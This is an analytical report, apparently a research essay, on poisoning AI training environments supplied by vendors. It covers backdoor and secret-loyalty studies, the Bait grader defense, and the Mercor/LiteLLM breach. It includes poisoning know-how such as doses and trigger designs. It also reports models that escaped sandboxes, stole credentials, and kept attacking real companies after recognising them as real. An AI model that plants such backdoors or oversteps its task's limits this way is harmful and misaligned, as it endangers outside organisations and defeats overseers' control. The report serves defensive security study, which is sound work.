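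Wright's rule of thumb is that teams should stop and repair an environment if it causes more than 5% of rollouts to fail. That limit is reasonable for catching unreliable software, but it could miss poisoning. Guo and colleagues' poisoned tasks made up less than 5% of every training set, so a collection with the same share of poisoned tasks could stay under the limit even if every one of them counted as a failure.

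Some flawed environments pass these checks. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the company's production environments in which a model could cheat. Monitoring had caught models cheating in some of them during real training runs, so those environments had passed whatever checks came before. In simulations with a clear grader, the newly trained model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The model never carried out such attacks before this training.

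Yet the same model seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader. One of the researchers wrote that ordinary audits of its behavior gave very little sign that anything was wrong. Like Anthropic's 2025 study, the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments. But it does show that a developer can't rely on testing the finished model to catch problems it missed in the environments. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion after its models reached real computer systems during security tests, because its audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior that serious.

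All this arguably makes sabotage sound easier than it is. The poison in most experiments is crude. Anyone who opened one of Guo and colleagues' tasks would have seen a harmful request in it, and monitoring of the training data caught the poison in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Attack researchers usually measure what happens when poison reaches a model, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether it would get past a careful reader.

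This argument is strongest for short instructions and recordings in plain language. It is weaker for graders with many weighted parts and simulated offices with hundreds of files that no reviewer reads in full. It also assumes that somebody opens the task, and Anthropic had more environments than its available staff could review. A developer could greatly reduce the risk of crude poison by using a language model to check whether every file's contents suit the task's stated purpose. Poison that looks like normal work would be harder to find, but researchers have also done less to show that it works when delivered through a grader.

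### Testing a grader with bad answers

A developer can also test a grader directly by giving it an answer that should score badly. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a defense for companies that train models for customers, using tasks and a reward function (the grader) that the customer supplies. These companies are in a similar position to a developer using a vendor's environments, because an outsider decides what to reward.

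Huang and colleagues used the commercial training service Tinker to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a grader that gave high scores to harmful answers. The model's average harmfulness on three safety tests, as rated by a judging model, rose from about 2 to 67 out of 100. The researchers write that such an attack can cost as little as $20.

Their defense, Bait, mixes openly harmful answers from a second model into each group of answers before the grader sees them. In the main experiments, 6 of the 24 answers in a group were bait. The defender then compares the average rewards:

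$$\delta = \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{bait}}) - \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{model}})$$

An honest grader should score the model's own answers above the bait answers, which makes δ negative. If δ is zero or positive, Bait treats the grader as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in the group. Training then discourages the behavior the grader rewarded. The model is not trained on the bait answers.

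Huang and colleagues tested Bait on models that practiced an ordinary task: an arithmetic game, household chores in a text-based simulation, or online shopping. Harmful requests made up about 20% of the training material.

| Ordinary task | Harmfulness without Bait | Harmfulness with Bait | Task accuracy without Bait | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game (EZPoints) | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9 | 95.7 |
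| Household chores (AlfWorld) | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0 | 61.1 |
| Average | 49.7 | 14.5 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

In the arithmetic game, the protected model was about as harmless after training as before. Results for the other two tasks varied a lot between runs. Bait increased training time by 3.8% and needed 46.7% more memory, mainly to run the second model.

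Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful grader had scored. Early in training, it also wrongly flagged up to 75% of the harmless groups. The model was then failing nearly every ordinary task, so all the rewards were zero and the two averages were equal. These false alarms did no damage because reversing the sign of a zero reward doesn't change it.

The researchers also give a mathematical limit on how often Bait can miss a harmful grader. With ε bait answers in a group of *G*, an expected gap of β between the two averages, and rewards between 0 and *C*, the probability of a miss is at most

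$$2\exp\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon, G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

With 6 bait answers out of 24, the theorem guarantees a miss rate below 10% only if the gap is as wide as the scale allows. If the gap is half that wide, the theorem only guarantees a miss rate of at most 94%, so the measured results are better evidence for Bait than the theorem is.

An attacker who knows about Bait can try to hide by giving zero reward to the answers that look most like bait. This raised the share of misses to about 30%, but it didn't make the model more harmful. The attacker couldn't reliably tell the bait from the model's own harmful answers, and so withheld rewards from some of the behavior the attack was meant to encourage. Bait was more vulnerable with only one bait answer per group. In that setup, the attack raised harmfulness from 6.1 to 13.7.

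A developer that buys environments could use the method more easily than a training service can, because it has the vendor's grader on its own computers and could test the grader with bad answers before training. Many graders also score one attempt at a time, so they could not pick out the highest-scoring answers in a group.

The main limitation of bait answers is that the defender must know what a bad answer looks like. Huang and colleagues used openly harmful answers, and the poison they tested was just as obvious because it came from published collections of harmful prompts. Bait would probably have missed Guo and colleagues' attack. Their grader accurately checked the answer to a math problem, so a bait answer that complied with the harmful request but got the math wrong would have scored zero. To detect a grader that encourages insecure code, a developer would need bait programs that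 work but have security flaws. A hidden loyalty would be even harder to detect, because the developer would have to guess whom the model was being trained to serve.

The models in these experiments were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the attack seemed to work less well on the larger ones. Without Bait, harmfulness reached 37.1 in a model with 2 billion parameters but only 11.2 in one with 8 billion, so the defense may have less harm to prevent in a leading model.

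### Checking one delivery at a time

Reviewers who approve tasks separately could miss a manipulation that depends on several files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) demonstrated this with software that surrounds a finished model. They altered a script that prepares the model's input and output, and a settings file that the script reads. The hidden function ran only when both altered files were present and matched. They tested the design with fifteen models, both open and closed. The manipulation was easy to spot when it was all in one file, but when it was split between two, an inspector had to examine how the files worked together to find it.

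Their attack changed what users saw without changing the model, and it didn't involve training, so it is relevant to environments only by analogy. An environment also has parts that different people may review, such as the instruction, the simulated world and the grader. Some of its code may come from a shared package that the vendor delivered months earlier. A clause in the grader might seem pointless until someone reads the document it refers to.

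A poisoned environment can change a model only through rollouts, in which all the parts run together on the developer's computers. Checks on assembled environments and their rollouts, like IQuest's, therefore have a better chance of finding an attack split across files than a review of each file separately. For deployed models, Arif and colleagues similarly recommend software that verifies the files and records how they behave when they run.

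Comparing tasks with one another can also help reveal a backdoor, because its trigger has to appear in many tasks for the model to learn it. An odd phrase or formatting choice in a single task looks like the author's style, but it would be much harder to explain if it appeared in 200 tasks from one vendor, always alongside the same unusual scoring rule. A developer can search for such patterns only if it keeps a vendor's deliveries together and knows who wrote each task.

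Some faults are in the code or settings that environments share. During its review in the spring, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally included a model's written reasoning in what they rewarded, a mistake much like Google's. Several incorrect settings in the system that runs the environments caused this. Inspecting each purchased task would not have found them, and it would also miss tampering with a shared package. Developers therefore need to check shared code whenever it changes, even if they have already approved every task that uses it.

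### Quality review and security review

No leading developer appears to have published a procedure for detecting deliberate tampering in the environments it buys. Anthropic's August account of its environment review is the most detailed from any of them. It covers reward hacking, broken tasks and mistaken settings, but doesn't discuss dishonest vendors. Some of the company's high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review in August, but Anthropic's concern was that its models might break out of them.

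Documents about individual models have the same emphasis. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, Anthropic (2026) investigates reward hacking in the finished model. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview does consider poisoned training data, but as something the model might do to its successors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's August risk report lists the same danger among eight. The August report also distinguishes misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that somebody engineers, for instance through data poisoning, so the company has clearly thought about human attackers.

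In a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it expected backdoors from intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", as NDTV reported. Testing may miss these backdoors, which makes checks before training more important, but Anthropic has said much less about those checks than about its tests of finished models.

Anthropic has published security practices for another group of outsiders, the organizations that test its unreleased models' hacking abilities. It asks them to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also asks them to make sure the task is solvable, because a model that can't complete a task is more likely to look for a way around its limits. Anthropic introduced these practices after its models reached real systems through a testing company's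 misconfigured environment. The practices are meant to contain the model and would do little to reveal whether the people who built the environment had tampered with it.

IQuest is unusually open about its methods, but its report also treats the model as the possible source of cheating. OpenAI's published account of its training environments is about isolation, and Google's reports on Gemini 4 Argon describe a scoring mistake by the company itself.

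Developers may well do more than they publish. They have a good reason to keep the details secret, since an attacker who knew how a filter worked could design poison to get past it. But a company could still say that it checks vendors' work for tampering, and how often, without revealing those details. Anthropic overlooked at least one important group of outsiders, the contractors who rate and converse with its models. Its first risk report, published in February, did not treat the platforms they use as a possible source of risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and Anthropic had relied on vendors to vet them.

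## What has gone wrong at vendors so far

Developers depend on outside companies for much of their security, and this caused serious trouble twice in 2026. Hackers broke into the data contractor Mercor and downloaded information from its systems. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, accidentally left some of its test environments connected to the internet, and models from three developers attacked real organizations. Nobody has reported poisoning in either case, but both give some idea of how well vendors protect themselves and how soon developers notice a problem.

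### How hackers got into Mercor

The attack on Mercor began on March 19, 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP published a tampered version of Trivy, a free tool that checks programs for security flaws. Trivy's users included LiteLLM, an open-source package that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, an analysis by the security firm Snyk, reports that LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically when it built new releases, and that the tampered tool stole the credential LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. On March 24 the group used that credential to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM under the project's real name. These versions collected passwords, access keys and other credentials from the computers that ran them and sent them to the hackers.

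The tampered LiteLLM versions appeared on March 24, according to *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), an analysis by another security firm, Datadog. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says they were online for roughly 40 minutes but wrongly dates them to March 27, the day Datadog says the hackers tampered with a different package, Telnyx.

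The 40-minute figure comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but the same notice warns everyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours. Snyk's timeline puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine, when PyPI blocked the package, at about 13:38, about three hours later. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time between upload and quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably the most accurate because PyPI runs the registry and has its records.

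The hackers might have gone unnoticed for longer if they had made fewer mistakes. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch found the malicious package because it used up all his computer's memory, which Snyk considers an accidental side effect. When users began to discuss the problem publicly, the hackers posted 88 comments from 73 accounts in under two minutes to bury the discussion. They then used a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen account to close it.

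Many users installed the malicious versions automatically. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version available, and some training environments install their packages the same way. People who used LiteLLM's official container were safe because it fixes the version of each package. According to Snyk, checking the downloaded file against the registry's record would not have helped, because the hackers had published with genuine credentials and the file matched the record.

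LiteLLM made its release process more secure afterwards, but hackers compromised it again on October 21. LiteLLM has acknowledged that this time its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. A signature shows which system released a file, so it offers little protection once an attacker can use that system. A vendor's signature on an environment would have the same weakness.

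### What the intruder took

Mercor was among the companies that had installed the malicious package. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to contractors on file with the state of Massachusetts, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and March 30 and downloaded data. Mercor also says in the letter that it detected the activity quickly, although by those dates detection could have taken nearly a week.

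In a public statement in June, Mercor (2026) reported the results of its investigation, which it conducted with help from outside specialists such as Google's Mandiant. It said the incident affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, but no employee data. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

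Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The Record had earlier reported a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. It is unclear how the gang got the data, since researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP. Security researchers think the two groups may have been working together.

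The Next Web breaks the four terabytes down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. It attributes these figures to court filings and the hackers. The court filings add little support, because the complaint took its figures from public reports, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page about the case by the law firm Hausfeld. Mercor's June statement doesn't give a total.

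According to one of the lawsuits, more than 40,000 people were affected. That would be about 0.8% of Mercor's experts, so the figure could be right even though Mercor calls the group very limited.

The most worrying possibility for AI developers was that the hackers had learned how the developers train their models. Mercor works for several competing developers. The breach may have exposed their criteria for choosing data and their instructions for labeling it, according to The Next Web, which relayed a report in Wired. Nobody has published a list of what was in the stolen customer material.

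### How customers and investors reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor soon after the breach. A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, April 2026), and in July 茄子 wrote that the work had not resumed. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had ended the relationship after a security review.

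OpenAI investigated the breach but did not pause its projects, according to The Next Web. Anthropic declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal. Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with the reports about Meta, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

Contractors filed the first class action on April 1, and by April 22 there were at least seven. Some of the complaints go beyond the breach and allege, for example, that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor disputes the allegations and calls them speculative.

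None of this did much visible damage to Mercor's business. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, according to 茄子. By July the company was already discussing the $20 billion valuation at which it raised money in November. Foody had personally invested in the environment startup Deeptune before Mercor bought it, which raises a possible conflict of interest (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

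Mercor's recovery is some evidence against Hovde's argument that vendors have to protect their reputations to keep their customers. Mercor apparently lost one very large customer, yet its value doubled. Customers might react more harshly to a vendor that knowingly sold them poisoned tasks than to one that hackers robbed. Still, a vendor deciding how much to spend on security could reasonably conclude from this case that it could survive a breach.

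### Whether anyone altered Mercor's products

Mercor's letter and June statement are both about stolen information. Neither mentions changes to tasks, graders or recordings, or whether the investigators looked for any. But Mercor shared separate findings with each customer, so it may have told them more. Published remarks from Meta and OpenAI don't address the question either.

The intruder may have been able to change Mercor's files, because the malware stole access keys as well as passwords, and a key that can read a company's stored files can often change them too. Mercor hasn't published which keys the hackers obtained or what those keys allowed. A large customer buying 50,000 tasks a month, the figure Foody has mentioned, would receive more than 11,000 in the week that the intruder had access. Guo and colleagues needed 200 to plant a backdoor, though they worked with much smaller models.

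The hackers behind the LiteLLM attack went from Trivy to LiteLLM within six days by way of several other projects, using credentials from one victim to tamper with the software of the next. Datadog therefore advised affected companies to replace their passwords and, if the malware had reached a system that releases software, to review what that system had recently released. For Mercor, the equivalent would be to review the tasks it delivered after March 24.

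LiteLLM reviewed its own products in this way and published the results. It compared its earlier releases, from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, with the source code they were supposed to contain, and found that they all matched. A vendor could check its tasks against their edit history in much the same way and tell customers the outcome without revealing the tasks, provided the intruder could not also have altered the history.

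There are good reasons to doubt that anyone tampered with Mercor's tasks. The gang that claimed to have the data wanted to sell it, and would have earned nothing by altering tasks. An intruder would also have needed time to learn how Mercor's graders work and which tasks were about to go to which customer. A week is enough time to copy a lot of data, but not long to plan a change to a model that would survive the rest of training.

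### The unauthorized use of Mythos

Besides exposing personal data, the breach may have helped a small group from a private online chat gain access to a restricted Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. The group was using it the day it was announced.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic and already had some access. It also reports that the group guessed where to find the model using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* gives a similar account, but both articles rely on the same Bloomberg report, so they do not confirm each other.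 Anthropic told Bloomberg only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments."

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks and did not attack anyone with it. Its members could send requests to the model, but there is no indication that they could copy or change it.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the breach harmed at least one customer in a way that is hard to judge from the amount of data stolen. Details such as how a company names its systems are not very sensitive on their own, but they became useful because someone else had a working login. A person planning to poison a model could combine stolen information with a contractor's access in the same way. For instance, they could use leaked documents to find out which of a vendor's projects a developer cares about most, then apply to work on one of them.

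### One testing company, three developers

Irregular's case was an accident and involved tests of finished models rather than training. It is relevant because the developers were using an outside company's environment that had a serious fault, and neither they nor Irregular had noticed it.

In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. But the test machines were online, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. When a model looked for its target and found real systems, it generally assumed they were part of the exercise.

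Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had led to a real attack, on three organizations in total:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually recognized that the company was real, but it didn't stop.
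- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

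The earliest of these attacks happened in April, but nobody noticed until late July. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed a different incident on July 21. Two of the three victims had not detected anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website that shared a name with the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) also attributes the incident to a misconfigured test environment. The descriptions of this incident and the one involving Opus 4.7 are so alike that both models may have been working on the same exercise, although neither developer has confirmed this. In early August, Meta became the third developer to report an incident at Irregular.

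Several other incidents became public at about the same time and are easy to confuse. Only the cases in the first two rows below came from Irregular's mistake.

| Models involved | Who ran the test | How they reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, in three incidents | Anthropic, with Irregular's environment | Left open by mistake |
| OpenAI's (a real website) and Meta's | Irregular's environment | Left open by mistake |
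| OpenAI's (the AI platform Hugging Face) | OpenAI itself | Escaped through an unknown software flaw |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's | UK AI Security Institute | The institute allowed it on purpose |

An Irregular spokesperson called the problems at the three developers "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). The company would not tell Martin whether the issue had affected other clients. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company SentinelOne told Bloomberg there might be victims nobody knows about.

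One fault at Irregular reached three direct competitors. Each had its own security staff and a strong reason to care whether a model with hacking abilities could get online.

The developers' checks also missed the environment's internet connection, which anyone can detect by trying to connect to a website from the machine. Anthropic has acknowledged that either company could have prevented the attacks or made them less likely by checking the connections beforehand and reading more of the records. Each side apparently believed the environment was sealed and had little reason to test it. Developers could make the same kind of mistake about a vendor's vetting of its contractors, or about who is responsible for reading a grader's code.

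The attacks occurred in about one run in 23,500, so a person who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review, but it knew what to look for, and someone searching for poisoned tasks rarely would.

The Irregular case shows that a developer can use an outside company's environment for about three months without knowing an important fact about it. Developers may check training environments more carefully than tests, though, and the case doesn't show how often those checks fail.

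### Weak controls on contractors

Vendors have also left client data exposed without being hacked. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages of client documents, some of them labeled confidential, in online files that anyone with the link could open. The clients included Google, Meta and xAI. Scale responded that it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

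These documents tell contractors how to write tasks and which answers to prefer. An outsider who could edit them might influence the work of many honest contractors, who would have no reason to suspect the instructions.

Vendors can also be wrong about who is doing the work. Some approved contractors sell or rent out their accounts, and other people get work under false identities. Most of them probably just want the money, and some live in countries where the vendor doesn't hire. But if someone later finds a suspicious task, the vendor's records will name the wrong person, and any background check will have covered the account's owner rather than the person who used it.

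To prevent this kind of fraud, vendors can record interviews, inspect identity documents and monitor contractors' screens, but the data they collect can be stolen. The lawsuits against Mercor allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. If the hackers did get videos and identity documents, criminals could use them to impersonate real lawyers or doctors at other vendors.

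States have used false identities to place workers in remote jobs on a large scale. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies under stolen identities. That scheme mainly earned money for the North Korean government. It is unclear whether any state has placed workers at an AI data vendor, by this method or another.

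### No known case of poisoning

There appears to be no publicly known case of anyone deliberately poisoning an environment that a vendor sold to an AI developer. Developers have bought environments in large numbers since 2024, and at least one, Anthropic, now searches its training records on a huge scale for strange behavior. If attacks were common and clumsy, someone would probably have found one by now.

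The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against careful attacks than against careless ones. Most of the failures described here became public because somebody did something conspicuous or got lucky. The LiteLLM malware crashed a computer, Lapsus$ advertised its stolen data, and Anthropic reviewed its old tests only after another company's models had escaped. A saboteur would have no reason to advertise an attack, and even a developer that found a poisoned task might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers.

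These cases do show that outsiders can get into a major vendor without much effort aimed at that vendor in particular. TeamPCP released its malware to everyone who used LiteLLM, including Mercor, which supplies several of the leading developers. An attacker who chose a vendor deliberately could study its staff and software first. Many vendors are also much smaller than Mercor and probably spend far less on security.

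However, access is only the first step in a poisoning attack, and there is no evidence that anyone in these cases tried to go further. Hackers can try to sell stolen data within days, while someone who poisons a task may wait months for any result.

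## Who would attack through a vendor, and what other routes they have

An attacker who poisons a vendor's tasks may have to wait months to learn whether it worked, so they must want something that quicker crimes can't provide. They must also prefer a vendor to the other routes to a model: planting text on the open web, recruiting someone at the developer, or breaking into the developer's systems. Researchers have measured parts of the web route but little about the others, so most entries in this table are judgments.

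| | Open web | Vendor | Insider at the developer | Break-in at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Access needed | None | A job, a bribe or a stolen login | A trusted employee | Lasting access to well-defended systems |
| Control over the result | Very low | Moderate | High | High if the intruder can change data or models |
| Chance of being caught | Low | Moderate | Fairly high | Moderate |
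| Chance of reaching training | About 4% for a posted comment | High | Very high | High |

### Planting text on the open web

According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 by putting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek trained on. The backdoor let users get around the model's safety rules. Pliny worked alone, from outside the company.

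The best-known estimate of how many documents it takes to poison a model is 250. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

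When they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. That range is much larger than the one in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but the result doesn't settle what happens in reinforcement learning.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is of little use to most attackers, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behavior and tracked it through post-training. They trained models on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run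 a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time.

The table gives results after all post-training, as the percentage of test requests for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. One trigger was ordinary text that could turn up naturally on a target's computers. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

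| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Post-training hardly weakened the strongest backdoor, which worked on 92.0% of requests after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The command almost never appeared without a trigger. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, so leading models may be easier to poison this way, but they are far larger than any model in the experiment.

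The 0.1% dose also amounted to about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. With 2,500, the rare-string backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run, and the researchers did not try small doses with the more effective trigger. So 250 is a poor guide to how many documents a useful backdoor would need.

Planted text also has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of simulated comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters of an openly documented training set:

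$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 comments into training. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section, and an automated program could post on all of them. But the comments averaged 38 words, much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 might not be enough. Getting 500,000 comments into training would require posting more than 12 million.

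Graf and colleagues also used planted text to make models favor one company over a competitor. Poisoning 0.1% of the text raised this preference by 19 percentage points in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Only 2.6 points of that increase remained after clean fine-tuning.

Even if a developer used only half of the tasks it bought, a poisoned task would be about 13 times as likely to reach training as a posted comment. This supports Draganov's view that the vendor is the easier route. The web still has advantages for an attacker, because one comment can reach every developer that collects the page and an anonymous comment leaves no contract or payment record.

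An attacker could poison both the first stage of training and post-training. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that poison split between the two may look harmless at each stage. Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as usually private and safe, but that assumption is risky for a developer that buys the data from a dozen companies.

### Going through the developer

An insider can get material into training without relying on luck. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties, ahead of foreign adversaries. A chief executive who had replaced employees with obedient AI systems could have them build a loyal successor model without any other person knowing, and so would not need a vendor.

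An outsider would have to recruit an employee, who has a lot to lose. Banerjee and Aarne expect anyone caught to be prosecuted, under American espionage law if a foreign government is involved. As far as they know, no court has decided whether computer-fraud law covers an employee who tampers with a model using legitimate access. A vendor's contractor could presumably also argue in their defense that their access was legitimate.

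Nobody has published the price of a bribe, but reviewers' pay gives some idea. Mercor offered them $80–100 an hour, so an attacker could match a full year's income for at most about $210,000. At the other extreme, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, according to Brundage in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Stuxnet had to reach machines that were not connected to the internet, so breaking into an AI developer should usually cost much less.

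Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarizes a study by the research organization RAND that counted 38 ways to steal a model's weights or training data. Tampering is harder than theft because the intruder has to change something without being noticed. Banerjee and Aarne point out that crude changes to the weights are easy to notice, since developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each one performs. Altering training data or swapping in another model would be safer for the attacker. An intruder who could only read files might still help an accomplice at a vendor by finding out what the developer's filters look for.

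### What different attackers could want

An attacker's simplest aim is sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work. An attacker could also try to make the model serve them through a political bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to catch most sabotage, and repeated questions on political subjects to catch a broad bias.

States have the most reason to use a vendor. They can pay people for years without seeing a result, and they could use a backdoor in a coding model as soon as the developer released it. Getting caught could bring sanctions or retaliation, so they would especially want an attack that looks like a contractor's mistake. Banerjee suspects that the most successful sabotage operations stay secret because neither side wants to publicize them.

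Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models yet, partly because AI isn't essential to developing weapons. That judgment may soon be out of date. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, military personnel already use leading models on classified networks and to support targeting.

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main attackers because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill. They consider a scheme to make models recommend certain investments, but it would work only if traders followed the advice at the right time. Their argument is weaker for agents, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor would let its owner run programs on other people's computers, and criminals already sell that kind of access. The months of waiting would still put off most gangs. A gang could get money sooner by breaking into a vendor, claiming to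 have poisoned some of its tasks, and demanding payment. The vendor would struggle to disprove the claim even if it were false.

A rival developer could benefit if a competitor wasted a training run on bad graders. But the damage might last only weeks, because the competitor could drop the vendor and go back to an earlier version of its model. The rival would also risk lawsuits and prosecution. A rival with influence over a vendor would probably gain more by watching what its competitors order.

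Other companies might want models to recommend their products. A model training in a simulated shop will choose most brands some of the time, so a biased grader could reinforce the choice of a particular brand. Most of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted disappeared during fine-tuning, but a preference taught later would be followed by less training that could remove it.

A disgruntled contractor already has access but can rarely change much, and may not want to spend months or years producing enough material for a backdoor. The most likely result is a few broken tasks, unless the contractor maintains shared grading code or works for someone more patient.

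Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorists, who they think would mostly attempt crude attacks on public data, and AI systems with goals of their own. Such a system might not need to break in, because vendors already use models to write tasks. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably can't carry out such an attack.

### Why a loyalty takes more than a trigger

Unlike a model with a simple backdoor, a loyal model has to judge what would help its principal. It also has to learn when to do nothing, because favoring its principal too often will reveal its loyalty.

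Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger compared the two in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that could benefit that politician. The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model refused because the user did not hold such views or favored a different politician.

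The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations where they were meant to. A fixed trigger, trained under matching conditions, worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples.

The refusals trained the model not to act on its loyalty in the wrong conversations. When the researchers left them out, the 7-billion-parameter model acted on its loyalty slightly more often when it was supposed to, but it also did so in 22% of conversations with users who lacked the extreme views (up from 1.5%) and 19% of conversations about the wrong politician (up from zero).

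These figures don't prove that a loyalty needs 60 times as much data, because the researchers weren't looking for the smallest training set that would work. The amount can also vary a lot between simple backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to make a hidden tool call. Across 161 training runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and the backdoor became common only from about 1,000. The retail agent in *Malice in Agentland* needed about 100 poisoned examples.

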